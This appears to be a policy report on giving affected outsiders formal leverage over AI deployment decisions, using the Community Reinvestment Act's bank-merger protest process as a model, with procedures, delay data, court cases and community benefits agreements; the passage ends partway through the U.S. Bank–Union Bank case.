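# Giving affected third parties formal leverage over AI deployment decisions

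## What it means to give outsiders leverage over a regulated decision

Many firms need a public authority's permission for certain actions, such as merging with another bank or selling a new drug. Usually only the firm and the regulator take part in the decision. The firm supplies the information and argues for approval, and the regulator examines the case and decides. But the decision may also harm people outside this process. When two banks merge and close a branch, for example, the customers who relied on that branch lose it, although they had no part in the talks that led to the approval.

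The regulator's job is to protect those customers, but it may know little about them and deals far more often with the firm. One possible remedy is to give affected people a formal right in the procedure, so that the firm has a reason to bargain with them. Such a right gives them leverage, which is the ability to impose a burden on the firm or lift one.

The same problem arises when a company releases an AI system, or when an employer, a hospital or a welfare office starts using one on people who did not choose it. American banking has nearly fifty years of experience with a right of this kind. Under the Community Reinvestment Act (CRA) of 1977, community groups can object when a bank seeks permission to merge. In this report, the applicant is the firm asking for permission, and an objector is a person or group outside the firm and the regulator that opposes the application or seeks conditions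 on it.

### Redlining and the origins of the Act

A lender that redlines an area refuses credit to people because of where they live, regardless of their finances. The name comes from maps. Moore (1997), in *Community Reinvestment Act and Its Impact on Bank Mergers*, retells a story from Tom Fox, who helped write the CRA. A loan officer in Chicago pulled a map from a drawer and told Fox that a neighborhood outlined in red was off limits for loans.

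Federal policy had encouraged redlining. The Federal Housing Administration began insuring mortgages in 1934. Its staff concluded, according to Federal Reserve History's *Redlining* (2023), that no loan could be sound in a neighborhood where Black people lived or might come to live, because property values there might decline. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 outlawed racially motivated redlining. Community groups believed that lenders were still doing it but had trouble proving it, because volunteers had to search mortgage records by hand in county buildings.

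In 1975, Congress passed the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, which required lenders to start reporting where they made their loans. Activists in Chicago found that six local lenders had made 75 percent of their conventional home loans that year in the suburbs and only 22 percent in the city, according to Federal Reserve History's *Community Reinvestment Act of 1977* (2023). Lenders argued that such simple figures were not good evidence of discrimination and attributed the gap to low demand in the city. The activists answered that redlining itself depressed demand by discouraging development in the city and encouraging it in the suburbs.

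Robert Kuttner, then the chief investigator of the Senate Banking Committee, recalled in The American Prospect that the next law came out of a 1976 meeting with community leaders, where the committee's staff decided to go beyond disclosure and require lending in redlined areas. Lenders and some regulators objected that this would interfere with the free flow of funds and might lead to a centrally planned financial system. Arthur Burns, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, testified that removing existing legal barriers would do more for access to credit than adding new ones. Supporters replied that banks held public charters and benefited from federal deposit insurance, so they owed something to the places where they collected deposits.

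### What the Act requires

Congress passed a milder law than this history might suggest. Moore notes that it did not prohibit discrimination in lending, and that a leading activist had objected to the bill for that reason. Congress assumed that a bank could invest in its own community and still make a profit, and did not intend the law to make banks subsidize charities.

The U.S. Code's *Community Reinvestment* chapter requires the federal agencies that supervise banks to assess each bank's record of serving borrowers throughout its community. That includes people in low- and moderate-income neighborhoods, but the law does not ask banks to lend unsafely. The agencies must then consider that record when the bank applies for certain permissions, such as to open or move a branch, or to merge with or buy another bank. This requirement does not cover decisions to close a branch or stop offering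 a type of loan. The law imposes no fines, so a bank with a poor record that applies for none of these permissions risks little beyond bad publicity.

Community groups could build on a phrase already in merger law, the "convenience and needs" of the community. The Banking Act of 1935 had made this a factor in deciding whether a bank should receive deposit insurance. Moore shows that the phrase entered merger law to help banks. In 1963 the Supreme Court held that antitrust law applied to bank mergers, and that wider economic benefits could not justify a merger likely to lessen competition. Congress responded in 1966 by allowing such a merger if its benefits for the community's convenience and needs clearly outweighed the harm to competition. Regulators have since had to examine convenience and needs in every bank merger, along with competition and the banks' financial soundness.

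Before 1977, regulators could already consider how a merging bank treated poor neighborhoods, but they were reluctant to do so. In 1975 the Federal Reserve Board dismissed concerns that the bank Marine Midland was failing the communities around its offices, and it resisted using its powers to "achieve favored social objectives". Two years later Burns told Congress that the Board had all the authority it needed. The CRA required the agencies to consider a bank's record but let them decide how much weight to give it.

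The agencies' examiners periodically review each bank's record and give it one of four ratings: outstanding, satisfactory, needs to improve, or substantial noncompliance. Since Congress amended the Act in 1989, the public has been able to see the rating and the written evaluation behind it. Examiners judge a bank within its assessment areas, which are broadly the places around its main office, branches and deposit-taking ATMs. According to Mayer Brown's *Here We Go Again* (2026), a large bank, currently one with assets of more than $1.649 billion, faces separate tests of its lending, investment and services. Smaller banks face simpler tests.

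These rules date from 1995. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, administers them along with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Federal Reserve. In October 2023 the three agencies adopted a replacement, but bank trade associations sued, and a federal court in Texas blocked the new rules in March 2024 before they took effect. The agencies still apply the 1995 rules, according to the OCC's *Community Reinvestment Act* (2026) bulletin.

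On July 31, 2026, the OCC and the FDIC proposed new rules for the banks they supervise. The same day, according to Orrick's *FDIC, OCC propose CRA reforms following vacatur motion on 2023 rule* (2026), they asked the Texas court to strike down the 2023 rules as they relate to those two agencies. The Federal Reserve did not join them. According to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC move to exit CRA appeal* (2026), it had reported earlier that month that it was "close to completion" of its own work on rescinding the 2023 rules.

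None of this changes the statutory duty to weigh a bank's record, but it could affect what an objector can prove. The OCC and FDIC proposal would exempt banks with assets between $1.65 billion and $10 billion from collecting and reporting CRA data. The two agencies have also asked the court to declare that future rules may not assess a bank's retail lending outside the areas where it takes deposits. For a bank that lends nationwide over the internet from a single office, that would determine who counts as its community.

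### Degrees of outside influence

The law can give outsiders anything from a chance to state their views to the power to stop a project. Five kinds of right are worth keeping apart, here from the weakest to the strongest:

- A right to comment: outsiders may send the authority their views, and the procedure runs on as before. Anyone could write to the OCC and the FDIC about their proposed rules until October 13, 2026.
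- An objection that changes the procedure: once someone objects, the authority must handle the application differently. A CRA protest, meaning a formal objection to a bank's application based on how it serves its communities, has this effect.
- Party status with access to evidence: the outsider takes part in the case alongside the applicant. When an American electricity company asks a state commission to let it raise prices, a consumer group that the commission admits as a party can typically demand documents from the company and question its witnesses.
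- A right to sue: the outsider can ask a court to suspend or overturn what the authority has done. The bank trade associations used this right against the 2023 rules.
- A veto: the project cannot go ahead without the outsider's consent. Under Australia's Aboriginal Land Rights (Northern Territory) Act of 1976, traditional owners can refuse to let a company explore for minerals on their land, and the government can override them only by declaring that the national interest requires it.

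A group can hold one of these rights without holding all the weaker ones. The trade associations, for example, could go to court even though nobody has party status in ordinary agency rulemaking.

The CRA protest is one of the objections that change the procedure. It begins as a letter opposing a bank's application, which regulators call an adverse comment. The Federal Reserve's *CRA and the Applications Process* asks only that the writer be specific and support the comment with facts about the bank. If the letter raises CRA issues, Federal Reserve staff review the bank's performance themselves. They may check examination reports, enforcement actions and lending data, and may ask the bank for more information. They also send the letter to the bank, consider its reply, and put the letter on the public record.

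Staff do the same kind of review even without a letter when a bank is rated below satisfactory. An objector can therefore subject a well-rated bank to scrutiny it would otherwise have avoided. The review may also affect the bank's application, since the OCC's rules allow it to deny the application or attach conditions based on the bank's record.

The right to file a CRA protest is weaker than standing, which is a legal entitlement to take part in a proceeding as a party or to challenge its result in court. Filing a protest does not make someone a party. The objector cannot compel the bank to produce documents or its officers to answer questions, and the regulator decides whether to hold a hearing.

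A bank's written evaluation has a public section and a confidential one. The statute, as published by govinfo, allows the agency to show the confidential section to the bank, but the objector has no comparable claim to see it. Filing a protest also doesn't guarantee a hearing in court, because judges apply their own tests to decide who may appeal.

However, a right's formal strength is a poor guide to the leverage it gives. A protest can delay a bank's merger, and banks have often responded by negotiating. These negotiations may lead to a community benefits agreement, in which a firm makes commitments to community groups, often while its application is pending. The National Community Reinvestment Coalition (NCRC), which negotiates such agreements for its member groups, describes them as a way for a merging bank to put in writing how it will satisfy the Community Reinvestment Act.

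### Licensing and deployment review for AI

Deploying an AI system means putting it to use. A developer may do this by offering a model to the public, and another organization may apply the model to its own patients, staff or claimants. A deployment review is a public authority's assessment of an AI system before or during its release or use. Licensing is a deployment review in which the law requires the authority's approval.

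Suppose a state labor department inspects hiring software every year and publishes its findings. That is a deployment review, and the vendor can keep selling the software even after a bad report. If the law barred the vendor from selling the software until the department approved it, the department would be licensing it. The vendor would then face an approval point, a moment when a firm needs an authority's permission to proceed.

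The CRA combines a periodic review with an approval point. The periodic examination resembles a deployment review without licensing, since the bank stays open whatever grade it receives. The grade starts to matter when the bank applies for approval to merge. Someone designing a similar right for AI would therefore have to check whether the law includes an approval point at which outsiders could object. Existing AI laws differ on this.

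Some features of banking may not carry over to AI. The residents of a bank's community live near one another, so they can meet, look up the bank's rating and form a group. Job applicants whom an AI system rejects may live anywhere and may never learn that a machine assessed them. The case for the CRA also rested on the idea that banks owed the public something in return for their charters and deposit insurance. An AI developer may have received nothing comparable, in which case its obligation would need another basis, such as the harm its system could do to people who never agreed to use it.

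A right of this kind would improve a decision about AI only if it led to a better decision, or better outcomes for people afterwards, than the regulator would have secured without the objection. Examples include a safer system or a usable appeal for people the system wrongly rejects. The gains might go to everyone the system affects, or mainly to the organizations that negotiate in their name. The applicant would have to spend time and money dealing with the objection, and patients or claimants might have to wait for a system that would have helped them until the objection is resolved.

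## How to object to a bank merger, step by step

Most large American banks belong to a bank holding company, a parent company that needs the Federal Reserve's approval before it can buy or merge with another. The company applies to one of the Federal Reserve's twelve regional Reserve Banks, the one for its region, which can approve routine cases and passes harder ones to the Board of Governors in Washington. An objection can turn a routine case into one that the Board must decide.

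In one recent case, the Ohio bank Fifth Third announced on October 6, 2025 that it would apply to buy Comerica. *As Capital One Bids on Fifth Third Partner Brex Reconsideration Sought* (Lee, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Fair Finance Watch took its objections to the Federal Reserve and the OCC within three days. Few objectors could have moved so fast, but Matthew Lee has contested bank mergers from the South Bronx since the 1990s. He writes as an opponent of this merger.

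### Notice and comment

A less experienced objector first has to find out about the merger. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Rules of Procedure* (1973) requires the applicant to publish a notice in a newspaper in the communities where the merging banks have their head offices. The public then has at least 30 days to comment. The Board also announces the application in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and in a weekly list. A customer who lives far from both head offices is unlikely to see any of these notices.

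By the time the notice appears, the bank may already have spent weeks talking to the regulator. *Fed Snubs New BIS Study of Data and Antitrust* (Lee, 2025) reports that Capital One and its lawyers spoke with Federal Reserve officials by phone and in person before the bank applied to buy Discover in March 2024. Lee requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act and received more than 1,000 redacted pages almost a year later. The Federal Reserve offers prospective applicants a pre-filing review, in which staff explain what to file and identify likely problems. The review does not settle any issue in advance, according to the Federal Reserve's *Banking Applications Semiannual Report*, but it gives the applicant a head start.

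The objection can be a plain letter, and each Reserve Bank has a community affairs officer who can explain what such letters usually contain. The letter must concern one of the factors the Board weighs in a merger, such as convenience and needs.

The objection must also reach the Federal Reserve before the comment period ends. The Board may give someone who has asked for a copy of the application up to 15 more days. It will also grant a reasonable extension if the objector and the applicant request one together, which gives them time to negotiate. Extra time can matter because the most useful facts may not be public at the start. In the Fifth Third case, Lee's organization, Inner City Press, had to file records requests to obtain a list of 80 branches the bank planned to close.

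### The test for a substantive comment

An objection that arrives on time changes the procedure only if it is substantive. Under Regulation Y, the Board's rule on bank holding companies, a comment qualifies unless it falls under one of a few exceptions. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) lists individual complaints, irrelevant issues, and claims that are frivolous, already considered or "wholly unsubstantiated". Staff apply these exceptions with the help of a 1997 letter known as SR 97-10, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Protested Proposals* (1997). It distinguishes comments that a Reserve Bank can deal with itself from those that must go to the Board:

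| Subject of the comment | The Reserve Bank can still decide if | The Board must generally decide if |
|---|---|---|
| One customer's rejected loan or foreclosure | the bank has good CRA and consumer compliance ratings | the facts suggest a pattern of unlawful lending or bear on the bank's CRA record |
| An issue that someone has raised before | the Board considered substantially the same comment about the same bank in the past year | the objector brings new data, a new study or evidence about a different area |
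| A violation of banking law | the objector offers no supporting facts, and Board staff agree | the objector offers some supporting facts, even unpersuasive ones |
| Employment discrimination | no court or agency has ruled on the dispute | a court or agency has found a violation |

The test requires relevance and some evidence, and leaves the merits to the Board. A letter that only accuses a bank of redlining fails the test. If the writer adds the bank's own lending figures for the neighborhood, the case goes to the Board, which may still find the figures unconvincing. A small group without a lawyer can meet this standard, and so can an objector with a weak case.

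### Where the delay comes from

The applicant has eight business days to reply to the objection in writing. This exchange adds little time. The objection matters more because it changes who decides and by when:

| Type of case | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fast track for well-run companies making smaller purchases | Reserve Bank or Board | Normally five business days after the comment period closes |
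| Ordinary application | Reserve Bank | 30 days after it accepts the application |
| Application with a substantive objection | Board | 60 days after the Reserve Bank accepts the application, unless the Board extends this |

Even with extensions, the Board must act within 91 days of receiving the complete record, or the application counts as approved. The record is not complete until the Board has the last relevant information it needs from outside the Federal Reserve, so the 91 days cannot start while the applicant still owes an important answer.

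Suppose a Reserve Bank accepts an application on March 1 and the comment period closes on March 31. On the fast track, the applicant would get a decision around April 7. A substantive objection moves the deadline to April 30. If the Board then extends the deadline and asks for lending data that the bank supplies on June 10, the Board has until September 9 to decide.

The requests for information can delay the process more than any other step. When an adverse comment raises a substantive issue about a bank's CRA record, Federal Reserve staff generally ask the applicant about it in such a request, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Protection Considerations in Bank Merger and Acquisition Applications* (2026). An applicant can shorten the process by answering quickly and fully, but it cannot control how many questions it receives.

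The largest mergers never qualify for the fast track, so an objection cannot remove them from it. Among other conditions, the acquired assets, adjusted for risk, may not exceed $7.5 billion, and Comerica was far above that limit. An objection to a merger of this size can still cause delay by raising issues that staff would not otherwise have pursued.

Meetings can add time. The Reserve Bank may bring the objector and the applicant together in private to narrow the issues and try to resolve their differences. The Board's General Counsel may also order a public meeting, where both sides present their case and other members of the public can testify. The meeting must take place within 30 days of the order, and it normally closes the public part of the record.

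A formal hearing before an administrative law judge is harder to get. The objector must explain why written evidence would not be enough, identify the disputed facts and summarize the evidence it would present. The Board must order a hearing only if the main supervisor of the bank being bought recommends against the merger.

Finally, the Board votes and publishes its reasons, and staff call the objector with the result. The banks must usually wait another 30 days before completing the merger, or 15 if the Justice Department agrees. In the Fifth Third case, the Board approved the purchase on January 13, 2026, 99 days after the announcement.

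Lee asked the Board to reconsider. A party to the application has 15 days to request this and should present relevant facts that it had good reason not to present earlier. The General Counsel then decides whether to grant the request. After the Board approved Capital One's purchase of Discover on April 18, 2025, House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2025) requested reconsideration on May 2, one day before the deadline. A coalition of community groups made the same request on May 12, in NCRC's *Organizations Ask Federal Reserve to Reconsider Approval* (2025). The deadline had passed by then, so the Board could reopen the case only on its own initiative.

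### How long protested mergers take

The Federal Reserve takes much longer to decide on mergers that draw adverse comments. The table below combines figures from the semiannual report and the Federal Reserve's *Bank Applications and M&A*, published in June 2026. It covers approved mergers and acquisitions and shows the number of days from when the Federal Reserve received the application to when it decided, including time spent waiting for the applicant's answers.

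| Year | Mergers without adverse comments | Average days | Median days | Mergers with adverse comments | Average days | Median days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 177 | 62 | 45 | 7 | 160 | 134 |
| 2022 | 139 | 73 | 47 | 16 | 208 | 165 |
| 2023 | 94 | 76 | 49 | 2 | 263 | 263 |
| 2024 | 94 | 101 | 58 | 5 | 233 | 165 |
| 2025 | 134 | 80 | 48 | 11 | 142 | 108 |

In 2025 the median merger that drew adverse comments took 108 days, compared with 48 days for the others. Only 18 of the 340 mergers that the Federal Reserve approved from 2023 to 2025 drew such comments.

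Mergers that draw objections would probably have taken longer than average even if nobody had objected, so the gap between the two groups does not measure how much time an objection adds. Community groups have the most reason to oppose large mergers, which affect many branches and may also raise concerns about competition or financial stability. A bank with a poor compliance record is likely to attract both objectors and closer scrutiny from staff.

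In Capital One's purchase of Discover, for example, the Federal Reserve's *Additional Information Request Related to the Application by Capital One Financial Corporation* (2025) is dated January 28, ten months after the bank applied, and staff sent further requests on February 19 and 26. But regulators were also dealing with Discover's misclassification of millions of consumer credit cards, which had cost merchants about $1 billion (regreport.info, 2025), so attributing the full thirteen months to the objectors would overstate their influence.

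Cases before the Board can also be slow for reasons unrelated to objections. In 2025 the Board acted on 16 merger applications, compared with 11 approved mergers that had drawn adverse comments. The median processing time for the 16 was 128 days, longer than for the protested mergers.

The samples are too small to support firm conclusions about trends. The 263-day figure for 2023 comes from two mergers. The average for protested mergers fell by 91 days between 2024 and 2025, but a few unusual cases could account for much of that. The table also leaves out applications that banks withdrew, so it would miss any merger a bank abandoned because of an objection.

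A better estimate would compare protested mergers with similar ones that drew no objection. For now, the rules are the best evidence that objections cause some delay, since a small, well-run bank loses fast-track review as soon as someone files a substantive objection. It is much less clear how many days an objection adds to a large, complicated merger.

In the Federal Reserve inspector general's *The Board Should Enhance Its Ability to Monitor the Efficiency and Timeliness* (2026), officials and staff named seven causes of delays in processing applications, including adverse comments. The others were late or incomplete answers from applicants, consultations with other agencies, background checks, complex policy issues, internal reviews of the final documents, and poor delegation of work. Some interviewees said that several employees in one division, including its director, separately reviewed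 the same application.

The inspector general could not confirm any of these explanations. The review covered banks with less than $10 billion in assets and examined 15 applications in detail. The Board's tracking system recorded when adverse comments arrived but not when managers finished their reviews or when the governors finished voting. Staff began recording such dates in spreadsheets in October 2023, but seven of the 15 applications had no spreadsheet, and some of the other spreadsheets were incomplete.

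This gap makes it hard to judge how much delay objections cause. If a protested application takes 150 days, the Board cannot readily tell whether staff spent that time investigating the objection or waiting for a manager's signature. The Board has since added the missing dates to its system and requires staff to record them for applications received from January 2026 onward. It plans to have a process for analyzing the data by early 2027.

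### What happens in court

An objector that loses at the Board can ask a federal appeals court to review the order. The Bank Holding Company Act gives this right to any "party aggrieved", and courts generally require the objector to have taken part in the Board's proceeding. Under the Constitution, the objector must also have standing, which means showing a concrete injury of its own that the order caused and that the court could remedy. CRA objectors have repeatedly failed to show standing.

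Gabe Kaimowitz, a lawyer in Florida, objected when First Union applied to buy another bank. Examiners had rated several of First Union's banks below satisfactory on the CRA, but the Board approved the purchase on condition that First Union carry out promised improvements. Kaimowitz had told his mostly Black clients that First Union served them poorly, and he argued that the approval damaged his reputation with them. The Eleventh Circuit dismissed his case for lack of standing in *Kaimowitz v. Board of Governors of Federal Reserve System* (1991). It found no such damage, since the Board had agreed that First Union's record was poor. The court noted in passing that Kaimowitz had not claimed to live in a low-income area or to be likely to seek a loan from either bank.

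Lee and Inner City Press tried to build on that remark when they challenged two mergers involving Chase Manhattan. They argued that they had taken part in the agency proceedings, that members of their group had been refused credit and would apply again, and that less competition would hurt them as bank customers. The Second Circuit held in *Lee v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (1997) that they had not demonstrated standing and, as an alternative ground, that their claims failed on the merits.

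On standing, the court found that taking part in the proceedings was not an injury. The petitioners had not named the members who were refused credit, or alleged that the merging banks had refused them or would do so. They also could not show that a different order would have helped. The CRA encourages banks to meet local credit needs but does not require them to lend to any particular person.

On the merits, the court had to accept the Board's factual findings if substantial evidence supported them. The Board's order approving Chase's merger with Chemical was 72 pages long, and 45 of those pages covered the banks' CRA performance. The court accepted the Board's view that mortgage data alone could not prove illegal discrimination. It also gave substantial weight to the Board's reading of banking law. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies on what statutes mean,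 but the Bank Holding Company Act itself requires courts to accept the Board's factual findings when substantial evidence supports them.

Later that year, Inner City Press challenged the approval of an application by Banc One. The D.C. Circuit dismissed the case in *Inner City Press v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (1997). The judges published the short opinion to emphasize that participating in the Board's proceedings does not by itself establish the injury that the Constitution requires. In *Exchange Bank v. Director of Office of Thrift* (1998), a federal trial court in the Northern District of Oklahoma applied the same principle to a bank that had protested another institution's application.

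None of these decisions bars every CRA objector from court. A named resident who had been refused a loan by one of the merging banks and had definite plans to apply again would have a stronger case, but would still have to show that blocking the merger would make a loan more likely. Congress was more generous to business rivals in the Bank Holding Company Act, which expressly allows a company that would become a competitor because of an acquisition to be a party before the Board and to seek review in court.

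Customers can also sue the banks directly under antitrust law, but that law protects competition, not lending to poor neighborhoods. Eighteen cardholders sued in 2025 to stop Capital One's purchase of Discover. A judge refused to delay the deal, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Preliminary injunction denied in bid to delay Capital One's Discover purchase* (2025). In March 2026 the court dismissed the case a second time but gave the plaintiffs one last chance to revise it, as reported in Law360's *Fry et al v. Capital One Financial Corp., et al*.

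With so little prospect of winning in court, community groups have to exert most of their influence before the Board decides.

### How regulators can narrow the right

Regulators set most of the protest procedure in their own rules, which they can change without Congress amending the CRA. The Federal Reserve did so when it created its current fast track in 1997. It had argued in the Federal Register (1996) that a merger application should focus on the merger and not become a review of everything the applicant had done. It kept the 30-day comment period and expected to continue treating the vast majority of comments as substantive.

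The OCC has changed its position on expedited merger approval more than once. Under its earlier expedited procedure, a merger won approval 15 days after the comment period closed if the banks were well capitalized, had passing CRA ratings and met certain other conditions. The OCC's *Business Combinations Under the Bank Merger Act* (2024) abolished this procedure. Supporters of the change had argued that each merger needed a fuller review.

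In May 2025 the OCC restored the expedited procedure with immediate effect, before inviting comments. According to a letter from NCRC (2025) opposing the change, the OCC argued that the 2024 rule had caused confusion and uncertainty and could discourage economically beneficial mergers. NCRC replied that two weeks is too short to judge how a merger will affect lending, even when both banks have passed their examinations. Mergers can disrupt a bank's compliance systems and replace the local staff community groups work with. NCRC also objected that the change puts the burden on poorly funded groups to show why a merger should leave the expedited track.

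The effect on objectors is mixed. They have less time, and an application that draws no objections can go through quickly. But they can now delay a merger by getting it removed from the expedited track, which did not exist under the 2024 rule.

In 2026, the FDIC proposed a rapid track for "de minimis" mergers, those too small to need much attention, under which the public could not object before approval. There is a reasonable case for lighter treatment, since these mergers are unlikely to threaten the wider financial system, few mergers of any size draw objections, and a month's wait may be a real burden for a tiny bank.

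A bank that is tiny by national standards can still matter a great deal locally. *Without a Comment Period, FDIC's Rapid Review Track for De Minimis Mergers* (Richardson, Mitchell and Flynn, 2026), a study for NCRC, identifies 530 banks small enough for other banks to buy through the rapid track. These banks have 901 branches in 558 counties. If all the branches closed, 112 of the counties would lose at least 30 percent of their bank branches, and 11 would lose every one. Between 117 and 197 of the branches are the last within two miles in urban areas or ten miles in rural ones.

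Richardson and colleagues stress that these figures show what is at risk and do not predict closures. A buyer may well keep a profitable branch open, especially if the branch has no local competition. But people who depend on the last branch in a rural area have more at stake than most bank customers, and under the proposal they could not object until after the FDIC had approved the merger.

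## How delay becomes a negotiated commitment

While a bank's application is pending, the bank and an objector can negotiate a community benefits agreement, because each controls something the other wants. The bank agrees to lend more, keep branches open or give money to local projects. In return, the objector agrees to drop its objection, stay silent or recommend approval.

Chip MacDonald, a lawyer who works on bank mergers, told Sagalow (2022) that banks sign agreements because doing so may speed up approval, address issues that groups raise during the review, and help the bank comply with the CRA. David Zaring, a professor at the Wharton School, told Sagalow that some banks court community groups before announcing a merger, hoping for favorable comments. The investment banker Frank Sorrentino told Sagalow and Mangulabnan (2023) that talking to protest groups had become "a whole separate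 workstream" in a merger.

An agreement may also spare the bank a stricter obligation imposed by regulators. For example, regulators required Stellar Bancorp, after a merger, to increase mortgage applications and approvals among African Americans. A bank that fails to meet such a condition risks enforcement action, whereas regulators do not enforce its agreements with community groups.

### The most a bank would pay

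Suppose a merger would save the buyer $200 million a year, and an objection would delay it by 60 days. The delay would cost the buyer about $33 million in lost savings ($200 million × 60/365).

The objection may also make the merger more likely to fail, either because the regulator rejects it or because the review lasts so long that one of the banks withdraws. Suppose the merger is worth $1 billion to the buyer after it has paid for the other bank, and settling would reduce the chance of failure by 2 percentage points. That reduction is worth $20 million to the buyer.

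The most the buyer would rationally pay to settle is roughly the sum of the two:

maximum payment = (annual savings × days saved ÷ 365) + (reduction in the chance of failure × value of the merger)

In this case the buyer's maximum is $53 million. If the objector demands more, the buyer does better by waiting out the objection. The objector's minimum depends on what it could expect to win for its community by continuing to object. If the regulator will probably approve the merger anyway, that may be very little, and the objector may settle for far less than $53 million. The objector also has to guess the buyer's maximum, since the buyer knows much more about its own costs.

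The maximum changes with the regulator's procedure:

| Situation | Days saved by settling | Reduction in the chance of failure | Most the buyer would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 60 | 2 points | $53 million |
| Approval is certain, but the date is not | 60 | None | $33 million |
| The date is fixed, but approval is uncertain | None | 2 points | $20 million |
| Approval is certain on a fixed date | None | None | Nothing |
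| Other objectors carry on after the settlement | 20 | 1 point | $21 million |

An objector therefore loses much of its leverage when the regulator has a fixed deadline, and the rest when approval is certain. The Federal Reserve's deadline is only partly fixed, because its 91-day limit starts when the record is complete. The last row shows why a bank would rather settle with a broad coalition than with one group at a time.

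The formula doesn't measure whether an objection is justified. A weak objection that causes 60 days of delay is worth as much to settle as a strong one that causes the same delay. This allows hold-up, which means extracting payment by threatening delay. The reverse problem is just as serious. A merger could do real harm to a neighborhood, but its residents would have no leverage if the regulator were certain to approve the merger on schedule.

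The example leaves out that savings from a merger usually build up over time and that the buyer keeps its purchase money while it waits, so 60 days may cost less than $33 million. It also leaves out that employees and customers of the other bank may leave during the wait, which would raise the cost. Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the Federal Trade Commission, raised a different concern with Sagalow: an expensive agreement could outweigh the benefits of a merger and stop it, even if the merger would have helped consumers. A buyer that expected to pay $50 million for an agreement would not propose a merger worth $40 million to it.

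For the largest mergers, the sums are much bigger. U.S. Bank's *U.S. Bancorp to acquire MUFG Union Bank* projected pre-tax savings of about $900 million a year, so 60 days would be worth up to $148 million. Capital One expected a pre-tax gain of $2.7 billion in 2027 from buying Discover, so 60 days would be worth about $444 million.

### What an agreement contains

U.S. Bank's plan for its purchase of Union Bank, a large Californian bank, shows what a detailed agreement looks like. It includes national goals, but most of the specific promises concern California, where Union Bank had most of its branches. U.S. Bank (2022) made these commitments there for 2023 to 2027:

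| Area | Commitment in California over five years |
|---|---|
| Mortgages | 30 percent more loans to lower-income borrowers, people of color and the neighborhoods where they live, worth at least $35.8 billion |
| Small businesses and farms | 25 percent more lending, worth at least $15 billion |
| Community development | 50 percent more loans and investments, for example in affordable housing, worth at least $9.3 billion |
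| Grants and contributions | $200 million, which is $73.3 million more than the two banks gave before |
| Branches | Five new branches in lower-income or mostly minority neighborhoods, and five more to open or preserve |
| Suppliers | 20 percent more spending with minority-owned, women-owned and certain other businesses |
| Oversight | Two meetings a year with a community advisory committee, one of them with the chief executive, and annual public updates |

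The first four rows add up to about $60 billion, the figure U.S. Bank announced for California. Grants are only a third of one percent of that total. Nearly all the rest is loans and investments, which the bank expects to get back with a return.

Smaller promises can matter more to the people they affect. U.S. Bank agreed not to close branches in certain California neighborhoods if the nearest other branch was more than a mile away, except for reasons outside its control. It also promised to keep front-line branch employees on the West Coast and to raise its minimum pay from $15 to $18 an hour.

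The wording leaves the bank some freedom. All the commitments are "subject to market conditions", although U.S. Bank agreed to discuss any change in the targets with the community coalitions first. If mortgage lending to a racial group failed to keep pace after two years, the bank had to meet community representatives to discuss it. The mortgage target also adds four overlapping categories. A loan to a lower-income Black borrower in a lower-income, mostly minority neighborhood fits all four, so the bank could count that loan four times unless it removed duplicates.

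### Headline value, additional lending and real cost

An agreement has at least three different values. The headline value includes everything the bank counts toward its target. Additional lending is the part the two banks would not have done anyway. The cost to the bank includes grants, extra staff, and any profit it loses by making these loans instead of others.

Suppose the buyer in the earlier example announces a $10 billion agreement, made up of $9.95 billion in loans and $50 million in grants. As separate companies, the two banks would have made $8 billion of the loans and $30 million of the grants, so the agreement adds $1.95 billion in loans and $20 million in grants. If each additional dollar lent earns the bank one cent less than it would in its next best use, the additional loans cost the bank about $20 million. With the additional grants, the agreement costs about $40 million,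 which is less than the $53 million the buyer would be willing to pay.

The U.S. Bank plan has the same gap between the headline figure and the additional lending. The bank described its $60 billion for California as at least 30 percent more than the two banks' combined baseline, which implies a baseline of about $46 billion and an increase of about $14 billion. Of the more than $100 billion planned nationwide, NCRC (2024) counted $32.3 billion as new money. The Star Tribune reported that only a small portion of the plan was new spending by the bank. Both descriptions can be accurate, because an additional mortgage is new money for the borrower but costs the bank less than a grant of the same size.

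All such estimates depend on the baseline. Most agreements use past lending, but a growing bank would probably have lent more anyway, and inflation alone raises the dollar value of loans. NCRC says its nine agreements with retail banks between 2020 and 2024 therefore included targets for the number of loans as well as their value.

### How NCRC prepares and negotiates

NCRC has negotiated more of these agreements than anyone else in recent years. As of mid-2026, its *Community Benefits Agreements* lists agreements with 22 bank groups since 2016, worth a combined $607.96 billion. That total adds up headline values, so it includes lending the banks would have done anyway. NCRC says more than half of it is for direct lending. The largest agreements are with U.S. Bank (more than $100 billion), PNC ($88 billion) and Huntington ($76.8 billion, reached in stages).

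NCRC usually negotiates with a bank during a merger, but it also sees an opening when a bank fails its CRA examination. To prepare, NCRC first analyzes the bank's local lending and reviews the results with its member organizations to find gaps. It compares the bank's community development loans and investments with those of similarly sized banks. It also calculates how concentrated the local banking market would become after a merger, using the same index as federal regulators.

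NCRC then asks the bank to attend local meetings, where members describe what their communities need and suggest changes to the bank's plans. Any current member may take part after agreeing to ground rules, and some join the talks with the bank's leaders. The process usually takes four or five months and leads to a five-year agreement. Community councils then advise the bank on carrying out the agreement and monitor progress.

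Four or five months is long compared with an ordinary merger review. If the bank and the groups start talking only when the bank applies, the regulator may decide before the talks finish, unless the objection or some other problem slows the review. Banks avoid this risk by starting talks before they announce a merger, and groups have the same reason to prepare their data early.

### U.S. Bank and Union Bank

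U.S. Bank agreed to buy Union Bank for about $8 billion in 2021. It expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2022, according to Summerfield. Soon after the announcement, it held six listening sessions with more than 200 community leaders, but it still had no agreement when regulators held a public meeting on March 8, 2022.

Several groups used the meeting to withhold their support. The California Reinvestment Coalition said it and 66 partner organizations would "oppose this merger unless U.S. Bank commits" to a detailed plan, as reported in American Banker's *Community groups withhold support of U.S. Bank-Union Bank deal*. NCRC's president, Jesse Van Tol, called the talks productive but unresolved. U.S. Bank's chief executive, Andy Cecere, said the bank was finalizing a plan of about $100 billion. Other organizations supported the merger without waiting for the final terms.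 OCC (2022) counted about 70 speakers in favor, 50 against and three neutral.

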